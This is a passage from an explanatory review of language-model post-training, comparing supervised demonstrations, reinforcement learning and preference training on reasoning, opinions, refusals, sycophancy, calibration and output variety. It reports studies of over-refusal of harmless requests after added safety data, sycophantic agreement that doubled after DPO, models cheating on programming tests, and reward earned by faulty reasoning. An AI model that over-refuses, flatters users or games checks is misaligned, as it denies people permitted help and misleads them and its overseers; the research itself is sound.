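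More surprisingly, the reinforcement-learned models usually gave answers on TruthfulQA that were both true and informative, unlike the cautious supervised model. Neither the prompts nor the scores supplied the facts in those answers. The pretraining text mixed into InstructGPT's reinforcement learning can't explain the gain either, because the model trained without it did slightly better. Most likely, GPT-3 already had the knowledge and reinforcement learning made the model use it.

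The share of answers that were both true and informative depended on the model and the prompt. For the smallest model, it rose only from 27% in the supervised version to 29% in InstructGPT. For the largest InstructGPT, it fell from 69% to 49% when the prompt told the model to reply "I have no comment" unless it was certain.

### New abilities or better selection

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before, or only makes it choose its best existing solutions more often. Most of the evidence comes from problems with checkable answers, where successes are easy to count. If reinforcement learning only selects among existing solutions, any solution missing from the starting model has to come from somewhere else, such as demonstrations.

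Yue and colleagues made the best-known case for selection. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. A model that has learned to solve new problems should do better than its starting model even when both get hundreds of attempts.

Whether reinforcement learning improves a model's results can depend on how many attempts the model gets at each problem. Suppose a base model solves problem A 30% of the time and problem B 2% of the time. After reinforcement learning, it solves A 90% of the time and B never. Its average success rate on one attempt rises from 16% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model almost always solves both, while the trained model solves only A.

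Models did better than their starting models after reinforcement learning when each had one or a few attempts, but the starting models did better when each had tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about nine points at 128 attempts. In another run, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) steadily fell. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult school mathematics competition, the base model could solve almost every problem that the trained model could.

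The loss of variety only partly explains why the trained model solved fewer problems than the base model over many attempts. When Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its outputs were as varied as the base model's, it still solved fewer. Sampling 32 answers per prompt during training instead of eight helped slightly, but the base model still solved more.

DeepSeek trained a seven-billion-parameter model to imitate long solutions written by its R1 model, and this model beat the corresponding base model at every number of attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that demonstrations from a stronger model can add new ways of reasoning, while current reinforcement learning doesn't. However, R1 itself learned to reason partly through reinforcement learning, which may have contributed to the methods it passed on. Those methods may also have already been present in R1's base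 model, which was much larger.

One objection is that pass@k gives credit for lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one 23% of the time. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports that some later studies graded the reasoning as well as the answer and found that reinforcement learning does encourage correct reasoning.

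Yue and colleagues checked for lucky answers by reading the solutions to the hardest questions that each model had solved. On a test of school mathematics, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 questions and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME, the figures were five of six and four of six. These checks make it unlikely that luck explains the whole result, but the AIME sample is very small. Their results on coding problems showed the same pattern and are better evidence, since a program is unlikely to pass a full set of tests by chance.

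Another objection is that the training runs were too short. Cai and colleagues cite work in which longer, carefully controlled reinforcement learning expanded the set of problems a model could solve. Yue and colleagues studied open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and did not settle whether much more training would change their result. Their findings describe the methods of early 2025 and don't set a limit on reinforcement learning in general.

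The disagreement is also partly about how many attempts a base model should get before we conclude that it can't solve a problem. Suppose a base model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts on average, and 90% of the time after training. In 256 attempts, the base model has only a 2.5% chance of solving it, so the trained model would seem to have a new ability. In 100,000 attempts, the base model would almost certainly solve it, so the same training would count as selecting an ability the model already had. For a user who asks once, the rise from 0.01% to 90% matters far more than whether the ability is called new.

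Cai and colleagues tried to get past the base model's limit by combining a few demonstrations with reinforcement learning. They gave each model 256 attempts at every training problem to find the problems it solved rarely or never. They fine-tuned the model on a teacher model's solutions to ten problems from each of these two groups. Then they ran reinforcement learning on problems matched to the model's level, including enough solvable ones to provide a training signal. They repeated the process three times, using about 60 demonstrations in all.

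The tests covered five models with seven or eight billion parameters, using two years of AIME and a broader mathematics test. On average, pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points over the starting models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. The main comparison changes both the demonstrations and the choice of problems, so it doesn't show how much the demonstrations contributed. Each year's AIME also has only 30 problems, so solving one more adds 3.3 points to that year's score.

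The results still suggest that a few demonstrations for problems on which every attempt fails may be enough for reinforcement learning to start working on those problems. The results don't show that people have to write the demonstrations.

### Training on demonstrations and comparisons together

In the usual order of stages, demonstrations determine only the starting probabilities and comparisons determine only the rewards, and the formula for the optimum multiplies the two. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Joint Demonstration and Preference Learning Improves Policy Alignment with Human Feedback*, argue that using the two kinds of data separately wastes information, because the demonstrations could also help train the reward model.

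Suppose two answers are equally good, and demonstrations have taught the starting model to give each about half the time. If a careless annotator marks one as better, the reward model may learn to score it higher. With a one-point gap and $\beta$, the weight on the penalty for moving away from the starting model, set to 1, the optimal policy gives that answer 73% of the time. With $\beta$ at 0.1, it gives that answer almost every time. The starting model's even split was evidence that the answers were equally good, but the reward model had no access to it.

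Their alternative trains a single reward function $r_\phi$ on both kinds of data. The reward function implies a model through the same formula as before,

$$p_\phi(y \mid x) \propto p_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r_\phi(x,y)/\beta}$$

and training maximises

$$\alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{demonstrations}}\left[\ln p_\phi(y \mid x)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{comparisons}}\left[\ln P_\phi(\text{preferred answer wins})\right]$$

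where $\alpha$ sets the weight of the demonstrations. To make a demonstrated answer more probable, training has to raise its reward relative to the answers that the model would otherwise write. A demonstration thus works much like a comparison in which the annotator's answer beats the model's. Setting $\alpha$ to zero gives back the ordinary reward-model and reinforcement learning stages.

Li and colleagues report that their method beat both RLHF and DPO by large margins on language models and simulated robots, especially when good comparisons were scarce. They cite earlier work by Ibarz and colleagues (2018), which found that combining demonstrations with preferences usually did much better than using either alone. A simpler method, ORPO, combines supervised fine-tuning and preference training in one session without a separate reward model, but Li and colleagues warn that it can fit its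 training data too closely.

Joint training depends on the demonstrations being better than what the model would write. They usually are early in training, but annotators usually preferred the summaries from Stiennon and colleagues' reinforcement-learned model to those written by Reddit users. If a developer kept treating the users' summaries as the winners, the reward model would usually be trained to prefer the summary that annotators liked less. A developer using joint training would therefore need to reduce $\alpha$ or replace the demonstrations as the model became better than the people who wrote them.

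## Whether demonstration quality matters after training on checkable answers

Reinforcement learning can reward only answers that the starting model sometimes gives, so better demonstrations might lead to a better final model. Researchers test this by fine-tuning copies of a model on different demonstrations, giving every copy the same reinforcement learning, and comparing the results. Checkable answers make the comparison easy because a program can mark both the training answers and the final test.

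Several of these studies report pass@k, the share of problems solved within $k$ attempts. Researchers usually sample more than $k$ answers to get a steadier estimate. If a model writes $n$ answers to a problem and $c$ of them are correct, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ answers drawn from the $n$ are all wrong. With 4 correct answers in 256, pass@1 is 1.6% and pass@64 is 69%.

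### Training on wrong solutions

In *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) deliberately corrupted their demonstrations. They used OLMo-2-1B, an open base model with about a billion parameters, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with human-written step-by-step solutions. Before any training, the model got 22% of the test questions right on one attempt.

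To find realistic errors, the researchers trained the model briefly with GRPO and sorted 601 of its wrong answers by hand. Six types of error accounted for 93.5% of them. A program then inserted one error into a correct solution and carried its consequences through the later steps.

In one problem, two-thirds of a class have brown eyes, half of the brown-eyed students have black hair, and six students have both. The correct solution doubles 6 to get 12 brown-eyed students, then multiplies by 3/2 to get a class of 18.

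| Error | Altered step | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong calculation | 6 × 2 = 10.41722 | 15.626 |
| Invented number | 8 × 2 = 16 | 24 |
| Wrong operation | 12 × 3 × 2 = 72 | 72 |
| Wrong quantity | 2 × 3/2 = 3 | 3 |
| Added step | 6 × 2 × 6 = 72 | 108 |
| Missing step | 12 × 3 = 36 | 36 |

Misra and colleagues corrupted between 10% and 100% of the solutions, in steps of ten percentage points, and put the error in either the first or the last calculation. They used six types of error and three pairings: wrong reasoning with a wrong answer, wrong reasoning with the correct answer, and correct reasoning with a wrong answer. This made 360 combinations, or 361 sets including the uncorrupted solutions. They fine-tuned a copy of the model on each set, then trained each copy with GRPO on the original GSM8K problems and their correct answers.

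The main results measure accuracy by pass@2. After supervised training, accuracy was 43.61% with unspoiled solutions and fell steadily as more solutions were spoiled, to an average of 13.80% when all of them were. After GRPO, the average at every level of corruption was within half a percentage point of the 60.71% reached from unspoiled solutions. Before GRPO, the worst model had an accuracy of almost zero, 43.57 points below the model trained on unspoiled solutions, but after GRPO no model was more than 1.83 points below that model.

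This recovery is surprising, because a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a group of answers that are all wrong. But the run was long, with 40,000 steps of eight answers each, or 320,000 answers. The worst starting model got about one answer in 5,000 right, so it would have produced around 60 correct answers even if it had never improved. A few successes could have taught it something that helped on every problem. Demonstrations with correct reasoning followed by a wrong answer lowered supervised accuracy the most, and a model that has picked up that habit only has to learn to copy its last result into the final line.

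### Eight wrong sums

Misra and colleagues also used a program to generate much simpler demonstrations, in sets of 8 to 256. Each has one line of arithmetic between the markers that enclose the reasoning, followed by a final answer. For example, a correct demonstration adds 26 and 760 to get 786, while an incorrect one gives the sum of 655 and 115 as 26.

| Demonstrations before GRPO | Accuracy after GRPO (pass@2) |
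|---|---|
| None | 35.00% |
| Full set of correct GSM8K solutions | 60.71% |
| Eight correct sums | 60.93% |
| Eight wrong sums | 69.30% |

The best set of correct sums led to an accuracy of almost 70%, so these results don't show that wrong sums teach more than correct ones. Nearly every set of sums, correct or wrong, led to higher accuracy than any of the 361 models trained on GSM8K solutions reached. The exception was the set of eight correct sums, but with so few examples, the result may depend heavily on which ones the model sees.

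Misra and colleagues conclude that models learn the form of an answer from demonstrations and the reasoning from reinforcement learning. LIMA argued that fine-tuning mostly teaches format, and this conclusion extends that argument to models that are later trained with reinforcement learning. They also found almost no correlation between models' accuracy before and after GRPO, with coefficients between −0.06 and 0.00. But most of these models had similar accuracy after GRPO, which left little variation to correlate with their earlier scores.

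The result for the model without demonstrations suggests that "form" here includes the format of the answer. The test accepted an answer only if it followed a particular marker, and this model formatted its solutions poorly. Given 32 attempts per problem, it solved 80.1% of the problems, less than ten points behind the others. It could evidently solve most of them but often failed to give its answer in a form the test accepted.

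The reason a few sums worked better than thousands of full solutions is less clear. Misra and colleagues suggest that the full solutions tied the model to particular strategies and left it less room to explore. The amount of training could also explain the difference, since at their settings eight examples give eight updates to the model and the full set gives about 6,900. Fine-tuning on eight full GSM8K solutions would help separate the two explanations.

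The study covers one small model and one dataset. Wrong demonstrations were harmless there, but the model was later trained with a reward based on correct answers to every problem. A developer without a reliable answer key couldn't count on the same recovery.

The accuracy figures also measure only final answers. In the problem about the class, a model could wrongly add the 12 brown-eyed students to the 6 with black hair and still get the correct answer, 18. That answer would earn full reward in training and full marks in the test. The results show that the models learned to reach correct answers, but they are weaker evidence that the models unlearned all their faulty reasoning.

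### Better scores before, worse scores after

Demonstrations can also differ in ways unrelated to correctness. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters on mathematics demonstrations written by reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1 and QwQ-32B. The researchers varied the number and length of the examples and how often training repeated them, then applied GRPO.

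In one comparison using Llama 3 8B, models trained on varied examples without repetition were about 5% less accurate than models trained on a smaller, repeated set before reinforcement learning, but about 6% more accurate afterwards. Training on the shortest solutions raised scores quickly at first, probably because they resembled what the model already wrote, but after reinforcement learning these models did clearly worse than models trained on a random selection.

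In most experiments, two passes through half the examples gave better final results than one pass through all of them, for the same amount of training. But eight passes gave a better supervised score and a worse final score than two. A developer who chose the number of passes by supervised accuracy would have done four times as much training and ended up with a worse model.

Unlike Misra and colleagues, Kang and colleagues found a relationship between scores before and after reinforcement learning. In one set of Llama models, the score before reinforcement learning explained 43% of the variation in the score afterward. Their models varied more than Misra's in ways that reinforcement learning might not undo, such as how consistently they produced one kind of solution.

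Pass@64 predicted the final results better than pass@1. Suppose one model always solves half the problems and never solves the rest, while another solves every problem half the time. Both have a pass@1 of 50%, but their pass@64 scores are 50% and almost 100%. GRPO gets more training signal from the second model, because its answers to each problem almost always include both correct and wrong ones. Kang and colleagues ranked models trained on different selections of demonstrations. Rankings by pass@64 had a correlation of 0.94 to 0.98 with the models' final ranking, compared with about 0.70 for rankings by pass@1.

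The Llama and Mistral models had already been through instruction training, so the experiments varied additional demonstrations rather than their first ones. Results also depended on the model. With Qwen3-4B-Base, most sets of demonstrations substantially raised the score after supervised training but led to a lower final score than reinforcement learning alone. The exceptions were a set of long solutions and an equal mixture of long and short ones.

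*GUI Exploration Lab* (2025) found a similar problem with repeated training on demonstrations. A vision-language model had to move between simulated app screens by clicking icons, and a program generated the demonstrations. The researchers fine-tuned copies of the model on them for one to five epochs before reinforcement learning. The one-epoch copy started with a lower reward but learned faster and settled at the highest reward. The comparison measures reward during training, not accuracy on new tasks, so it is weaker evidence about how well the final models navigated.

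### Changing the loss instead of the demonstrations

The way a model learns from demonstrations can matter even when their text stays the same. Wang, Salzmann and colleagues (2026), in *PriFT*, gave each token its own weight in the supervised loss:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t m_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

Ordinary fine-tuning sets every token's weight, $m_t$, to 1. An earlier method, DFT, sets it to the probability that the model currently gives the token. Tokens that are already probable then receive more weight, which makes them more probable still. One version of PriFT uses the probability from the model before fine-tuning, so each token's weight stays fixed during training. A token with an initial probability of 0.001 adds 6.9 to the loss in ordinary fine-tuning, but only 0.007 with this weight.

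This reduces the influence of an annotator's odd phrasing or typos, but it may also suppress a technical term that the model needs to learn. Another version, PriFT-mass, therefore adds up the probabilities of all tokens no more likely than the demonstrated one and keeps the demonstrated token if the total is at least half. This rule always keeps a demonstrated token that is the model's top choice, even if the model gives it a low probability.

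Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on 100,000 mathematical solutions, most of which a model had rewritten from existing material. They then trained it with DAPO, a reinforcement learning method related to GRPO. The table shows accuracy on five mathematics tests, with 16 attempts at each problem.

| Fine-tuning method | Average accuracy before | Average accuracy after | Pass@16 before | Pass@16 after |
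|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 23.2% | 42.7% | 55.0% | 70.2% |
| DFT | 36.4% | 39.6% | 57.4% | 59.4% |
| PriFT, probability | 36.7% | 46.2% | 63.8% | 70.2% |
| PriFT-mass | 39.2% | 47.7% | 65.6% | 67.6% |

DFT was 13 points ahead of ordinary fine-tuning before reinforcement learning and three points behind afterwards. DFT concentrates the model's probability on fewer solutions, so reinforcement learning may have had fewer to learn from. On a smaller model with 1.5 billion parameters, DFT was still three points ahead of ordinary fine-tuning after reinforcement learning.

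PriFT-mass had the highest average accuracy both before and after reinforcement learning, so a low supervised score is not an advantage in itself. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced the base model's average accuracy from 29.9% to 23.2%, so part of its later gain may have come from recovering that loss. These experiments compare ways of using demonstrations, but they don't show whether the demonstrations were needed, because they don't include reinforcement learning directly from the base model.

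### Skipping demonstrations

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the best-known model to learn reasoning without human-written demonstrations. DeepSeek applied GRPO directly to its V3 base model, using automatic checks of the answer and its format. R1-Zero could solve difficult mathematics and coding problems, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed languages.

For R1, DeepSeek first fine-tuned the same base model on a small collection of long worked solutions. Models, including R1-Zero, wrote the solutions, and human annotators refined them. This "cold start", as DeepSeek called it, made the reasoning easier to read. R1 then went through further rounds of supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so comparing the finished R1 with R1-Zero doesn't isolate the effect of the first demonstrations.

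Kang and colleagues point out that influential reports disagree about training on demonstrations before reinforcement learning. By their account, the R1 report calls it necessary, Meta's Llama 4 report warns that too much of it can constrain reinforcement learning, and another study found better results without it. R1-Zero shows that a strong base model can learn to reach correct answers without demonstrations, even if its reasoning is hard to follow.

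The case for keeping demonstrations is stronger when the model doesn't know the task's format. In *ACLArena*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B-Base directly with reinforcement learning on mathematics, and its score on the 2026 AIME competition rose from 6.5% to 25.8%. For searching and online shopping tasks, they first fine-tuned the model on filtered model-written answers, because the base model lacked the format for calling tools. They chose this order by judgement and did not report an experiment without the demonstrations, so their work is better evidence that the practice is sensible than of how much it helps.

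In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu and colleagues (2025) compared imitation with reinforcement learning on a card game and a street-navigation task. In the card game, the model combined four card values to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings counted as ten during training but as 11, 12 and 13 in a later test. Imitation worked well under the original rules but badly under the changed ones, while reinforcement learning improved performance under both.

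The models trained with reinforcement learning still started from demonstrations, which were correct solutions in a fixed format, the kind a program can produce. Without them, the model didn't follow the required format well enough to learn from the reward. Chu and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning could not restore performance under the new rules when the starting model had trained on its demonstrations for too long. Models did recover from training on wrong solutions on GSM8K, which suggests that too much imitation can be harder to undo than imitation of wrong reasoning.

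In *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning*, Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026) directly tested the effect of skipping demonstrations. Their models had to turn written descriptions of business processes into diagrams in a standard notation. The 1,552 demonstrations came from public collections and synthetic data. A program scored diagrams on how well they followed the notation's rules, how easy they were to understand, and how closely they matched a reference diagram.

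When the reward gave these three scores equal weight, Llama 3.1 8B produced 102 valid diagrams out of 105 after starting from demonstrations and 88 without them. Its average score for following the rules was 0.926 with demonstrations and 0.664 without. Qwen 2.5 14B followed the rules about equally well either way. Without demonstrations, its diagrams matched the references slightly better (0.601 against 0.567), but fewer were valid.

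Demonstrations did not help Llama with every reward. When Rombach and colleagues gave more weight to matching the reference, Llama produced 38 valid diagrams with demonstrations and 93 without. They also ran two separately programmed versions of the equal-weight reward, which should have behaved identically. Without demonstrations, Llama produced 88 valid diagrams with one version and 39 with the other. Because the same reward can give such different results, a single pair of runs is weak evidence that demonstrations are necessary. Both models had also already received general instruction training, so neither started entirely without demonstrations.

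### Which faults reinforcement learning can correct

The wrong GSM8K solutions that Misra and colleagues used all kept the format that the checking program required to give a reward. Only the mathematics was wrong, and training with the reward could correct that. Correct solutions without the final-answer marker might have been a worse starting point than these eight wrong ones. A stronger model may learn the format from an instruction alone, which would help explain why some models do well without demonstrations.

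Once a model produces answers that the program can mark, the variety of those answers matters more. Varied demonstrations can help, but a developer can still lose the benefit by training on them too many times or by using a loss that concentrates the model on its most likely solutions. Kang and colleagues cite work by Cen and colleagues (2025) in which hand-designed "exploratory" examples lowered performance after supervised fine-tuning but improved it after reinforcement learning. The goal at this stage is a model that solves many different problems at least some of the time.

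None of these experiments closely compares careful and careless human writing. People wrote the original solutions in the GSM8K study, but a program introduced the errors. The program couldn't process 560 of the 7,473 solutions because they skipped or implied steps. People often write this way, and it may affect a model differently from a wrong number in an otherwise complete solution. In the other experiments that varied the demonstrations, models or programs wrote most of the answers.

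Reinforcement learning can also correct only faults that change the reward. Suppose demonstrations have made a curt solution nine times as likely as a friendly one, and both reach the correct number. Both earn the same reward, so the optimal policy under a KL penalty still makes the curt solution nine times as likely. A developer could not detect this with an automatic check on mathematics, because the model's accuracy could be perfect in either tone.

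## Which values, tone and habits survive preference training

Annotators who compare answers read the whole text, so preference training can reward or discourage a model's tone, the opinions it states, the requests it refuses, how readily it agrees with users, and how long and varied its answers are. An automatic check on mathematics does not measure these traits. Preference training changes some of them a great deal and leaves others close to where the demonstrations set them.

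### Where InstructGPT's hedging came from

InstructGPT sometimes hedged on questions that had a clear answer. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that this depended on things like the cannonball's size and the distance, then listed several possible outcomes. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this was partly because they had told annotators to reward admissions of uncertainty when comparing outputs. Annotators may therefore have favoured hedged answers, and the reward model may have learned to score them highly.

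This explanation is plausible, but the finished model's answers can't confirm it, because annotators may also have hedged in the demonstrations they wrote, or the base model may have learned to hedge from the web. The TruthfulQA results complicate the explanation, because the supervised model was already cautious and reinforcement learning made the largest model's answers more informative.

To separate the effect of demonstrations on hedging from the effect of comparisons, a developer could prepare two sets of demonstrations, one plain and one hedged, and two sets of comparisons, only one of which rewards hedging. Training the same base model on each combination gives four final models. The hedging rates below are invented.

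| | Comparisons reward plain answers | Comparisons reward hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Plain demonstrations | 5% | 60% |
| Hedged demonstrations | 10% | 65% |

Here, changing the comparisons adds 55 points and changing the demonstrations adds only five, so the comparisons would be the main cause. A smaller experiment changes only one stage.

Ouyang and colleagues did not test how hedging changes when only the demonstrations or only the preference training is varied. Researchers have since changed one stage at a time to study models' stated opinions and the variety of their answers. Researchers studying models' agreement with users have varied the preference data but not the demonstrations. The best evidence on refusals comes from Google's Gemini models, with the later training stages removed altogether. Meta bases its conclusions about Llama 2's safety demonstrations on what its researchers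 saw during development.

### Stated opinions

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) measured the opinions that models express at many points during training. The study started from four base models, Llama 3 at 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen3 at 4 and 8 billion. Its 550 test questions covered 11 topics, including abortion and climate change, and came from prompts written by people in 75 countries. One question was "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?"

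Each model answered every question five times. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these judgements and agreed with 92%. Averaging over a topic's questions gives a value $v(s)$ for each stance $s$, and the drift during a stage of training is

$$M_s = v_{\text{after}}(s) - v_{\text{before}}(s)$$

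If support for immigration goes from 0.30 to 0.45, the drift is 0.15.

The researchers used two public datasets for supervised fine-tuning, WildChat, which contains real users' conversations with a chatbot, and Alpaca, which contains model-written instructions and answers. On immigration, WildChat raised the smallest Llama model's neutral score by 0.38, with most of the change in the first 9% of training. Alpaca hardly affected neutrality but raised support by 0.15. These shifts match the datasets, since about 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of Alpaca's were supportive. Both versions started from the same base model, so the different demonstrations must have caused the different opinions.

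Models wrote the answers in both datasets, so the experiment doesn't measure how annotators' own values reach a model. Bhatia and colleagues attribute WildChat's neutrality to GPT-3.5, which tended to give neutral answers that resembled refusals. GPT-3.5 had already been through RLHF, so an apparent effect of demonstrations in one model may have begun as an effect of preference training in an earlier one.

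The researchers next trained the supervised models on two public preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. They compared PPO, DPO and SIMPO, a DPO variant that doesn't use the starting model as a reference and largely stops adjusting the model once the preferred answer leads by a set margin. They concluded that this training caused little or no drift. The table shows how much support changed after training on UltraFeedback.

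| Topic | PPO | DPO | SIMPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +0.05 | +0.07 | +0.11 |
| Immigration | +0.11 | +0.02 | +0.18 |
| Climate change | +0.20 | +0.01 | +0.27 |

"Little or no" is too strong for some of these results. SIMPO's 0.18 rise on immigration was larger than the 0.15 Alpaca produced in the supervised stage. But no method came close to WildChat's 0.38, and most changes were much smaller.

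Preference training had little effect on opinions because the two answers in a pair usually took the same stance. They differed mostly in wordiness, tone and style. Suppose a reward model's score is the sum of a part for stance, $a$, and a part for style, $b$. The predicted choice between two answers depends on

$$r_1 - r_2 = (a_1 - a_2) + (b_1 - b_2)$$

If both answers support immigration, the reward model gives them the same value for stance, so the first bracket is zero. The annotator's choice can then only train the reward model on style, and the reward provides no signal for changing how often the model takes each side. That frequency can still drift if style and stance are correlated, for example because longer answers more often take a side.

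Bhatia and colleagues tested this explanation with pairs of answers that disagreed. For 9,453 prompts, another model wrote one answer supporting a position and one opposing it. The researchers marked the supporting answers as preferred in one version of the data and the opposing answers in the other. On immigration, PPO still moved the smallest Llama model's support by no more than 0.02, although a weaker KL penalty allowed more movement. DPO raised support by 0.53 when the supporting answers were preferred. When the opposing answers were preferred, DPO moved the model toward opposition, but opposition did not become its main stance. SIMPO raised support by 0.15.

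Preference training can change a model's opinions if the compared answers take different sides, but how much they change depends on the algorithm and the starting model. When annotators compare two polite, similar answers from one supervised model, the answers will seldom take different sides.

A 2026 experiment supports much of this account, though it isn't an exact replication. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, used multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys. They kept questions on which two groups' most common answers differed, including 200 that divided Democrats and Republicans. They then varied the share of training answers that matched the Democrats' from 0% to 100%. If a model matches the Democrats on $n_D$ questions and the Republicans on $n_R$, its score is

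$$\frac{n_D}{n_D + n_R}$$

so 0.5 means that it sides with each equally often.

The researchers fine-tuned 11 copies of Llama 3.1 8B, whose scores ranged from 0.00 to 0.99, and trained them again on new mixtures of answers. A second round of supervised fine-tuning largely erased the effect of the first, and every copy reached an even balance when 40% to 60% of the new answers were Democratic. DPO on a balanced dataset left each copy close to where it began, and the most one-sided copies needed a clear majority of opposing answers to reach balance. Some copies trained with GRPO did not reach balance with any mixture.

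A likely reason is that supervised fine-tuning pulls a model towards the proportions in its data, whereas in DPO equal numbers of opposing preference pairs tend to cancel out.

On questions that the training covered, all five combinations of methods produced answers more one-sided than the data, even when Liu and colleagues counted the probability of every option instead of just the most likely one. Having the model reason before answering mostly removed this exaggeration. If annotators lean modestly one way, a model that answers without reasoning first may lean further.

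Two models with the same final score can also differ in how easily an instruction changes their answers, depending on the early demonstrations they were trained on. The researchers tested models that had been trained in two stages and ended up favouring Democratic answers. Adding an instruction to choose the Republican answer changed 39% of the Democratic answers in models that had been neutral after the first stage, but only 14% in those that had favoured Democrats from the start.

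### Refusals

For Llama 2-Chat, Meta asked annotators to write prompts that might draw an unsafe answer and then to write a safe, helpful reply. The reply was supposed to deal with any immediate danger first, then explain the risks, and add further information where possible. Early in development, Touvron and colleagues saw that the model generalised from these demonstrations and often wrote more detailed safe answers than the average annotator.

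Meta therefore stopped after a few thousand safety demonstrations and switched entirely to preference training. It wanted the model to write more nuanced answers, and thought RLHF might also make it harder for users to get around the safety training. Annotators now wrote risky prompts and picked the safest of several model answers, and Meta trained a separate reward model for safety.

Meta's decision to collect preferences instead of more demonstrations makes sense if annotators can recognise a better answer than they would write. But Meta did not report training an otherwise identical model on more demonstrations, so its account doesn't show that preference training was necessary. In a separate test, Meta added safety data while keeping the other training data constant. The model handled risky prompts better but also refused more harmless requests, so a higher refusal rate alone isn't a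 sign of better safety training.

In 2026, interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind reported a more direct comparison in an informal post, *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties*. They applied only supervised fine-tuning to the base models behind Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, then compared these models with the production versions, which had also been through the later training stages.

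The two versions scored about the same on most of the tests. The tests covered unsafe answers to harmful requests, refusals of harmless requests that look dangerous, choices in ethical dilemmas, and how often the model cheated on a programming problem. The researchers did not expect this result, and they warn against applying it to other model families or to future versions of Gemini.

Gemini's result is consistent with Meta's experience. Supervised answers written by an earlier model may already reflect that model's preference training. Llama 2's annotators wrote their safety demonstrations themselves, so the model had no such answers to learn from.

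### Agreement, tone and length

A model can pick up a dishonest habit during preference training even when nobody is trying to teach it. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) studies sycophantic agreement, the tendency to go along with whatever a user says. In OLMo 3 7B, an open model with published training data, the rate more than doubled after direct preference optimization (DPO) and stayed high through reinforcement learning on checkable answers.

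The choice of preference data affected how much sycophantic agreement the model showed. One part of the data consisted of 125,000 pairs in which a 32-billion-parameter model wrote the preferred answer and a model about 50 times smaller wrote the rejected one. In another part, a GPT model judged the answers. When both runs started from the same supervised model, training on only the judged pairs led to less sycophantic agreement than training on only the large-and-small pairs. People did not choose the preferred answers in either part, so the size of the effect may not carry over to human comparisons.

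Honesty also includes expressing the right amount of confidence. When a well-calibrated model gives answers a 70% probability, about 70% of them are correct. The survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) notes that base models are often well calibrated and that RLHF can make them less so. This fits the reward's design, since RLHF raises the probability of preferred answers whether or not it then matches their chance of being correct.

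Demonstrations give a model its first conversational style, as LIMA's thousand examples did. But if the responses in ordinary comparisons differ mostly in wordiness and tone, preference training will probably change these more than it changes the model's opinions.

The evidence on length is consistent with this expectation but doesn't prove it. Stiennon and colleagues' RLHF summaries and InstructGPT's serendipity answer were both longer than the human-written ones, but neither case shows how long the final outputs would have been if the demonstrations had been twice as long and the comparisons unchanged.

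### Variety

A developer can measure the variety of a model's answers by asking it the same question many times. For *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023), Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each of 500 prompts and measured how much the answers differed in wording, in meaning and in whether they contradicted one another. All the models started from the seven-billion-parameter LLaMA, and the tasks were summarising Reddit posts and following instructions.

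Answers to the same prompt varied substantially less after RLHF than after supervised fine-tuning, and answers to different prompts also became more alike on some measures. But the RLHF models performed better on unfamiliar inputs, such as news articles when they had trained on Reddit posts. The summarisation result is particularly relevant because Reddit users wrote the demonstrations, whereas an OpenAI model wrote those used for instruction following.

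*Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* distinguishes variety in a model's next-token predictions from variety among its complete answers. It reports that the supervised and reward-based stages affect the two differently, so which stage appears responsible for a loss of variety can depend on which kind a study measures.

Newer measurements show that supervised fine-tuning can also remove most of the variety in a model's outputs. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) followed three lines of seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models from the same base. The Think line first learned from 2.3 million reasoning examples generated by two models. The Instruct line started from the Think line's supervised model and trained on answers from a wider range of sources. The RL-Zero models went straight from the base model to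 reinforcement learning. The table gives each change in variety of meaning as a percentage of the base model's variety, averaged over 15 tasks.

| Line | Supervised stage | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The Think line lost most of its variety while imitating two models, which left little for DPO to remove. Training on a wider range of answers restored some variety in the Instruct line, but DPO then removed much of it. The loss therefore can't be attributed to the same stage in every model. The comparison is flawed because the Instruct line had an extra round of supervised training as well as different data. Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge that the recovery partly reflects retraining a model that had already lost its variety.

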